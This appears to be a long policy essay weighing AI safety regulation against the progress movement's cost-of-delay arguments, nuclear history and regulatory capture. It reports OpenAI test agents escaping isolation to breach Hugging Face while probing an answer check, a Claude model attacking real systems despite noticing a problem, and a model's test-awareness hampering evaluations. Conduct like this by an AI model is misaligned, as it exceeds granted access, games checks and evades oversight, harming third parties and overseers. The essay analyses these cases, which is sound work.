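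### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect that people will stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the economy about as slowly as electricity did. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

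Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to protect people from uncontrolled AI too, because AI systems have to do well at small jobs before people trust them with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws and stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put a similar machine in charge of something important. A system might behave well only until it had enough power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think other AI tools can help detect it.

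"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Measurement can't do the same for the chance of a nuclear war, which depends on decisions nobody has made yet. If AI is more like the asteroid, it makes sense to fund research before imposing restrictions. But nobody knows how long AI researchers have to settle the question, whereas the astronomers knew they had seven years.

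The two writers take misuse more seriously, but they would put most of the defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check incoming messages for signs of fraud. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the criminal used AI.

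The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) rejects nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so the paper expects the limits to become harsher and still fail. It also argues that if only a few companies had powerful models, a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. It estimates that published models are only months behind the best private ones, but accepts that a short delay could give defenders time to prepare.

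The 2026 essay also makes clear that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because criminals don't have to retrain staff or reorganise before AI becomes useful to them, as factory owners do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the American government has done little to protect them because so many officials and agencies can block or delay a policy. This is awkward for libertarians who favour resilience because they distrust government, since much of that resilience depends on the same government spending money well and coordinating thousands of organisations.

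The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. California's SB 53 consists largely of such rules. Someone who accepts the essay's whole argument therefore has good reason to oppose licensing or a ban on publishing model weights, but much less reason to oppose a law like SB 53.

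*AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. This is a fair criticism of the argument from electricity. The critic still suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important for the United States and its allies to keep developing defences.

### What researchers learned in 2025 and 2026

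In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial to test whether AI could help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They gave about half of the 153 novices access to AI models, while the others had only the internet. The main outcome was how many people completed the core series of tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

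These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although chance could explain this too. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

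On misuse, the trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that hands-on skill is hard to learn from a screen. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with AI and none about loss of control.

The results for cyberattacks are more worrying. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can attack harmlessly. Taking over the company network on one range requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model averaged 16. The simulated company had no security staff fighting back, so the results are better evidence about attacks on poorly defended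 organisations than on a large bank. They are also evidence about misuse, because the testers told the model to attack.

On OpenAI's own scale, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Two days later, it began a limited release with restrictions on advanced hacking. The label mainly concerns misuse, but a system that can break into well-protected networks would also be harder to contain. OpenAI applies the definition to its own models, and outsiders can't easily check how many systems it counts as "many".

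The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most direct evidence about loss of control. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models without the filters that normally make them refuse such work. OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet, but they got out anyway. According to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that the models were its own.

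Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets, a database and internal credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to users. The harm was therefore far below the catastrophe thresholds in American law.

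Early reports described the agents as stealing the answers to their test. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they concluded that the agents had been trying to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Software that reads a model's written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running during these tests.

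Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the event was a real loss of control. But OpenAI had set them hacking problems and removed their usual restraints, and nothing in this account suggests that they sought power for its own sake. The break-in is also evidence of a risk of misuse, because a criminal could presumably use similar agents to attack other targets.

Anthropic's Claude also attacked real systems during a hacking exercise. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, it treated them as part of the exercise because it had been told that it had no internet access and given no limits on what it could attack. A person given the same instructions might have made the same mistake at first. More worryingly, the institute found that the model recognized a problem as it reasoned but continued anyway.

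Some evidence often cited in this debate is irrelevant to both dangers. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor were answering in May 2026, accepted that ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5% supported their view of AI and jobs. But those figures are almost no help in judging whether a model can attack a hospital or escape from a test.

### How sceptics responded to the break-in

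Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collected dismissive replies from social media. Some called the break-in a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had let its software attack a partner company and failed to notice for days. Others said the agents had no real intentions or were imitating stories about hackers. Newton replied that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care where the software got the idea.

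The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) makes the point about intentions more carefully, arguing that a virus can do complicated and coordinated damage to a body without feeling loyalty or fearing death, and so can an AI agent. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, similarly criticised talk of agents building "civilisations" and blamed OpenAI for encouraging it by describing its models as having "gone rogue". These are good reasons to choose words carefully, but viruses have killed millions of people without wanting anything, so the comparison gives little reassurance about AI.

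In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos said that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls on their own. His explanation doesn't depend on models having feelings, so someone who doubts that machines have minds can accept it and still support regulation.

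The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. The term fits an event to which an imperfect barrier, missing monitors and unusually permissive models all contributed. But where such accidents could be catastrophic, as with nuclear power, Perrow wanted to abandon the technology.

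Hugging Face's own defence gave the sceptics' policies their strongest support. Its staff couldn't use the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to analyse the attack, because both companies restrict work on cybersecurity, so they used a Chinese model instead. Schneier, a security expert, concludes that such restrictions can leave defenders worse off than attackers, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had warned. Ella Markianos, writing in Platformer, accepts the case for keeping published models available to defenders, but notes that a company can suspend a criminal's account only if the model is private. Giving trusted defenders special access would help with both problems, but someone would have to decide which defenders to trust.

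The break-in is harder to reconcile with the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, and that unreliable systems would fail at small jobs before anyone gave them important ones. At Hugging Face, the damage happened before any customer had adopted the system, during the testing that was supposed to reveal such failures. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that better monitoring would probably have prevented it, as one would expect of an engineering problem.

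These incidents also supply part of the missing reference class. If companies report them consistently, researchers can count how often agents escape from tests, how far they get and which safeguards stop them. That would make estimates of smaller accidents more reliable. But the counts could not show how often such an incident would lead to extinction, so people would still have to guess at that.

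## The cost of caution and the division in the progress movement

About 60 million people die each year. AI might prevent some of those deaths by finding new drugs or by making poor countries rich enough to afford existing ones. If so, a rule that delays AI by a year while researchers gather better evidence about its dangers would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Many in the progress movement complain that safety advocates don't count these deaths.

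The complaint follows from the movement's central premise that stagnation kills people because cures, energy and wealth never arrive. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Jason Crawford writes that fire, famine and plague have always killed people, and that science, technology and better institutions made the world safer over the last few centuries. He therefore treats safety as a product of progress. But he also thinks concern for safety has become an obsession, and he blames it for stunting nuclear power and delaying life-saving treatments.

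People could lose more from delaying AI than from delaying a single drug or machine. *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most later inventions because they depended on it. The essay cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour makes the economy grow at least ten times as fast.

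A rough calculation shows when a delay would do more good than harm. It counts only the eight billion people alive today and treats every death as equally bad.

| Share of all deaths that advanced AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.4 percentage points |
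| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. At that estimate, a year's delay would have to remove practically all of the risk to save as many lives as it lost. The median AI expert's estimate was 3%, at which the delay would have to remove about an eighth of the risk. At 10%, it would have to remove only one twenty-fifth.

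The table slightly understates the case for caution, because extinction would take decades of life from most of its victims, while many of those who die in an ordinary year are old. It also leaves out people who haven't been born. But it ignores the poverty and pain that faster growth would relieve, too. The cost-of-delay argument is strong for anyone who thinks the risk is tiny or that a delay would hardly reduce it, and weak for anyone who rejects both claims.

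### The nuclear comparison

Crawford bases his main warning on the history of American nuclear power. He fears that a new agency would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system, and that AI would then stall for decades.

The research publication Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, through accidents and air pollution. Gas kills about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. American utilities ordered roughly 250 reactors and cancelled about half of them. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If 120 of the cancelled reactors had run in place of coal plants, they would have prevented around 24,000 deaths a year, or nearly a million over forty years. In place of gas plants, they would have prevented fewer than 3,000 a year. The coal figure is probably too high for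 recent American plants, because much of the estimate is based on European plants with worse filters.

It's harder to say how many of those cancellations were the regulators' fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975, approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, but for most of those years nobody applied. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, after which growth slowed sharply. Interest rates also rose, which hurts nuclear power more than gas because nearly all the money for a nuclear plant is spent before it sells any electricity.

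Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in the cost of American reactors between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But indirect costs are hard to separate from the cost of regulation, because some of those supervisors were there to satisfy the regulator. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, got their licence in 2012 and still finished seven years late, at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

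Critics of the commission have a better argument against its rule that companies keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which sets no fixed end point. Whenever a company can afford to reduce the dose further, an inspector can call the reduction reasonable, so savings from better technology tend to be spent on more protection. The public also blames officials for a reactor accident but not for deaths from coal smoke. An agency that approved AI models would face the same pressure to be cautious, because far more people would hear about a disaster it had permitted than about a drug its caution had delayed.

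But reactor accidents have a known scale. The explosion and radiation sickness at Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and in 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. Coal kills more than that every year, so excessive caution about reactors was clearly a mistake. Nobody has comparable evidence that the worst AI accident would be so limited. Nuclear power's low death rate is also partly a result of the rules, and reactors might not have been as safe without them.

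Nuclear technology also includes weapons, and few libertarians want companies to sell bomb-grade uranium freely. Governments can permit reactors while forbidding bombs because the two need uranium enriched to very different levels. They can't separate safe uses of AI from dangerous ones as easily, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

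Mistaken regulation can at least be undone. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The change took half a century and came too late for the people who died in the meantime, but no law could undo an extinction. The nuclear record is a good reason to worry about an agency that licenses AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law like California's SB 53, which requires no licence.

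### Crawford and Collier

In June 2024 Crawford discussed AI with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Much of *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* covers points on which they agree. Collier calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake, and thinks that reasonable fears about nuclear weapons helped cause it. She can imagine her own side repeating the mistake with AI, because people who warn the public about a danger can't control how strongly the public reacts.

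Crawford thinks progress is fragile. For most of history, inventive periods were short, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going and sped up. He sees signs that progress has slowed again over the past fifty years. He says effective altruists think technology is almost unstoppable, and that their greatest efforts might slow it just enough to gain a decade or two to prevent extinction.

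This difference changes how long a delay a pause seems likely to cause. If the industry would certainly restart after a year, the delay is one year. If there is a 10% chance that a one-year pause turns into thirty years, as happened with reactor construction, the average delay is almost four years. Crawford's writing suggests that AI has momentum. In March 2026, after six weeks of building software with AI agents, he wrote that the technology was already changing the world. His fear makes more sense as a political prediction that public alarm could stop an industry that looks unstoppable to insiders.

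The two also disagree about putting numbers on AI risk. Crawford says that the progress community tends to invoke Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished gambles with known odds from situations in which nobody can state the odds. Collier partly agrees. She thinks that p(doom) lumps together very different outcomes and can give a false sense of rigour. But she finds it useful to build a numerical model, even when she later throws away the answer, because she notices things she would otherwise have missed. She also argues that if nobody can say anything about AI's future, then an explosion of growth and a few more centuries of business as usual are equally open. If Crawford instead means that the case for doom is weak, she says, he is making a factual claim and should defend it as one.

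Collier's argument is stronger, because Crawford wants companies to test their models thoroughly, and he can't judge whether this is worth the expense without a rough idea of how likely the danger is.

The two sides come closest to agreement on whether a society can choose which technologies arrive first. Bostrom's policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is called differential technological development, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. Collier stresses speeding up protective technologies, such as secure machines for making DNA, sewage monitoring that detects new viruses, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Crawford also wants the lamps. Collier once told friends that Crawford's movement would probably support them because ordinary colds reduce productivity, and two days later he posted exactly that argument.

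He accepts that people can and should steer technology, but thinks they usually can't tell in advance which inventions will prove harmful. Bostrom's paper is an awkward example for its supporters. In it, according to Collier, Bostrom considered building advanced AI sooner to protect people from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford fears that talk of steering soon becomes a general demand to slow down unless it comes with detailed plans for particular fields, and he thought this was already happening with AI.

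### What Crawford accepts and refuses

| Accepts | Refuses |
|---|---|
| Thorough testing before a model's release | A new agency that must approve AI systems before release |
| Monitoring of models in use | A duty to prove that a system is safe |
| Plans for more capable models, such as the companies' responsible scaling policies | Licences for chips, computing clusters or training runs |
| Stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks | Worldwide tracking of chips to enforce such licences |

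Crawford doesn't say who should make a reluctant company do the things in the left-hand column. His list would fit either a purely voluntary system or SB 53. Unlike much of his own movement, he wants technologists to look eagerly for AI's dangers. He argues that people who dismiss those dangers lose credibility, and that a worried public will adopt somebody else's plan if the optimists don't offer one.

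In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic suggested that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Crawford (2026) agreed that people had underrated such accidents, but he was no less worried about AI pursuing wrong goals, because developers are rapidly making AI more coherent. In the same February digest, he reproduced a call to strengthen cybersecurity and pandemic defences. Under the heading "AI regulation that kills creativity", he also shared Dean Ball's attack on a New York bill that would make estate agents who use AI file annual impact assessments. He states his views on agencies and licensing most clearly in the 2024 dialogue.

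Crawford's alternative to an approval agency depends heavily on testing before release, and the digest also reports problems with such testing. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Chris Painter, who works on preparing for advanced AI, warned that it was becoming hard to rule out any danger with question-and-answer tests. If the tests stop working, Crawford will have to accept releases that nobody can show to be safe or consider some of the measures he has rejected.

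### Techno-optimists and defensive accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Under the heading "The Enemy", it describes a sixty-year campaign against technology that uses names such as existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But he also calls deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder", which leaves little room for honest disagreement about safety. He lists the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism as one of his movement's patron saints, and most accelerationists share his distrust of safety advocates.

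Andreessen's murder charge is a version of the cost-of-delay argument that leaves out the numbers. If an official who delays a cure is responsible for the death of every patient it would have saved, then a developer who takes a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is responsible for 80 million expected deaths. Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay. *Techno-Humanism Is Techno-Optimism for the 21st Century*, a sympathetic critique, compares his philosophy to early economic theories, which were often right for their time and sometimes disastrously wrong later.

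The physicist Michael Nielsen worked on AI until 2015, wrote a book about neural networks, and then began to wonder whether he should be working on technology at all. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks how people can benefit from science while supplying enough safety for civilisation to flourish. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap, simple instructions that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. A superintelligent system might speed up their discovery, and it would be dangerous in a doomsday cult's hands even if it obeyed every order. Most of his fears don't depend on a machine rebellion, so he thinks the main issue is how much power the system confers, regardless of who controls it.

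Nielsen also explains why this argument so rarely persuades sceptics. They reasonably ask for a detailed route to disaster, but any route a person can describe today doesn't take a superhuman mind to find, and people who can think of a good one are reluctant to publish it. A convincing warning might also lead people to prevent the disaster. These obstacles are real, but they would make a false alarm just as hard to refute. Nielsen admits that he relies partly on intuition, and suggests that physicists and chemists find such dangers more plausible than economists do because they have a better feel for what matter can do.

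Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, responded to Andreessen in November 2023 by proposing "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, including vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and fact-checking tools. He prefers those that work without a central authority. The approach appeals to libertarians because they can pay for it themselves and it doesn't require banning anything.

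Defence may not always be possible. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented, and thinks that suppressing the research might then be the only protection. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that if liability rules weren't enough, governments might prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need new permission from international bodies every week to keep running. This is very close to the worldwide control of chips that Crawford calls draconian, even though most people would place Buterin on the optimists' side.

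### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models the trade-off with a hypothetical AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors stay at the new level of consumption for ever.

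After T years of running the AI, consumption is e^(0.1T) times its present level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). Each additional year raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% chance of losing everything. Because 10% divided by 1% is ten, society should keep running the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. In the United States, average consumption is about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid danger. That is roughly six times annual consumption, so society should switch the AI on.

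It should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

- If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With today's consumption set at 1, the ratio is 6 + ln(c), which reaches ten when c is about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
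- If gamma is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c and can never exceed 7. The ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Society stops after 4.5 years, having taken a 4% chance of extinction.

Changing one assumption about the value of money cuts the risk of human extinction that society should accept from one in three to one in twenty-five. The yearly risk from the technology matters just as much. If it is 2%, the stopping point falls from ten to five. The ratio is already six, so society shouldn't switch the AI on at all. Jones acknowledges that he made up both risk figures.

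His second model calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction is worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. It can include AI that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from a simplified baseline of 100 years to 200. It also covers the extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
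|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With gamma at 2, infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little, because well-being is 6 today and can't rise above 7. If the alternative were no growth, the most anyone should risk for it is a one-in-seven, or 14%, chance of extinction. Ordinary growth would provide about half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7%. Jones notes that much of economics uses values of gamma above 1, and he finds the results for lower values unappealing because they would justify almost any risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

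Longer lives change the answer because a lower death rate, like a lower risk of extinction, improves people's chances of staying alive. That gain doesn't shrink as people grow richer, whereas the value of extra consumption does. This supports the progress movement's emphasis on cures and suggests that its usual argument about abundance is weaker, at least in rich countries. Poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, so in Jones's model they should accept more risk than the rich, and most of the people now deciding how fast to build AI are very rich.

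Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's infinite-consumption case with gamma at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same. If AI doubles lifespans, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. But Jones assumes that without AI, death rates never improve. That's hard to believe, and if ordinary medicine would eventually double lifespans anyway, the gain from taking the risk is much smaller. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree.

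### Delay instead of refusal

In Jones's model, society can use the AI or do without it, though he acknowledges that it might do better to wait until research had made the AI safer. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* extends his model for effective altruists and adds the option of pausing. Its author found a programming error, and the corrected code, published in August 2025, made a pause the best choice in some cases. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Its author worried that selfish developers who valued their own survival would accept even more risk, so making AI safer might only encourage them to deploy it sooner.

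*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most aggressive recent version of the argument that delay does harm. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without better medicine. In its simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, but would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Because 40 is about 3% of 1,400, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy unless the chance of disaster exceeds 97%.

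Bostrom doesn't treat 97% as an acceptable risk. His fuller models allow for safety research and for the possibility that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth. The best strategy in these models is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people who already exist, and in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that he has left out the aim of minimising existential risk. That omission matters a great deal because he did the most to make existential risk a subject of study. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

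By the summer of 2026 much of the dispute was about speed. In July many people in the AI industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called for the ability to slow the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement*, on the usually pro-growth blog Noahpinion, warned that slowing AI should not be taken lightly. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that most signers want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to. In his account, the opponents expect progress that is very fast by historical standards, while the signers fear something far faster and want to be able to stop it.

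The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a much longer delay that would put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said that people must avoid the risks if they want the abundance. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and prevent half of all deaths, about 300 million more people would die during the ten-year wait. The plan would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly four percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Fewer people would die if less powerful AI kept producing cures in the meantime.

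Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tries to quantify the effects of a shorter delay. The preprint uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of full-speed development. In the model, a regulator caps the monthly risk but allows each stage of development to be at most a year late, so that a rival can't catch up. The company spends the first months entirely on safety research and then develops its models at the original pace. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep that pace, and can use the rest for safety.

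In one version of this policy, the risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. That would be a small loss for such a large reduction in risk, although the 75% is the group's judgement and most of the other figures are assumptions too. The result also depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research were only half as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the one-year deadline.

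## Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

If every AI developer has to slow down by the same amount, the leading company keeps its lead. Many libertarians and investors therefore suspect that the leading developers ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competition.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked on regulation in the federal government, gave this suspicion its best-known form in 1983. Baptists in parts of the United States campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed the bans because they closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups didn't have to conspire or even meet, and a politician could help the bootleggers while giving the Baptists' reasons in public.

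The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, safe from startups and free models. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thinks they did after the 2008 financial crisis, when new banking rules left the biggest banks even bigger. He also counted some campaigners as bootleggers, because they earn salaries or grants by warning about AI. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he has a financial interest in the outcome too.

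Andreessen later described meetings in which Biden administration officials told him not to fund AI startups, because two or three big companies would work closely with the government. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) treats his account as proof of a plan to turn the industry into a cartel. The evidence is Andreessen's memory of the meetings, and he said he was partly paraphrasing.

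People who talk about regulatory capture may mean that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules passed, that rules raise rivals' costs regardless of anyone's motive, or that the regulator will end up serving the companies it regulates. Any one could be true without the others.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has made the accusation of exaggeration most forcefully. In May 2025 he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but he said Anthropic was hyping them far beyond the evidence and suggested that it had an agenda. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). But a warning can be true even if the company giving it has an agenda, just as bootleggers profited from the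 Sunday bans whether or not alcohol was bad for people. Sacks needs separate evidence that the danger is small, and his case has been harder to make since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The idea that regulators come to serve the companies they regulate comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. But that board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe.

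The FAA's closeness to Boeing made its oversight of the 737 MAX too lax. The agency let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the plane, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Safety advocates therefore have as much reason as startups to worry about regulatory capture.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for tests, reports and lawyers, whatever its size.

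| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Cost if only companies above $500 million must comply |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | Nothing |
| $200 million | 2.5% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without a threshold, the smallest company's burden is 2,500 times as heavy as the largest company's, but startups pay nothing if there is one. California's SB 53 has such a threshold for its fuller duties, so the usual complaint that safety rules burden startups is weak against it. Townhall predicts that if Congress ties federal approval to model size, Anthropic will clear the threshold and startups won't, but a company below the threshold wouldn't need approval.

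The burden still falls most heavily on the smallest company above the line, which may be the most likely to challenge the leaders. It can easily afford $5 million, but it might not be able to afford embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. If a law required the same $200 million a year from every company, it would take a third of the revenue of a company with $600 million, compared with 0.4% for one with $50 billion. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, but its costs wouldn't fall in exact proportion to its size.

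Delay can also hurt a newcomer more than expense does. In August 2026 Sacks said compulsory testing before release would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a newcomer with only one model has nothing to sell. A revenue threshold would protect the newcomer until it had grown.

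A cautious regulator would probably also want more proof of safety from developers that publish their models' weights than from companies that host their models, because nobody can recall published weights. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor, but for a commercial reason, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy nor outspend it. Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and Townhall expects that gap to close unless Washington keeps it open. Meta is a large company, but startups that build on free models would lose as well.

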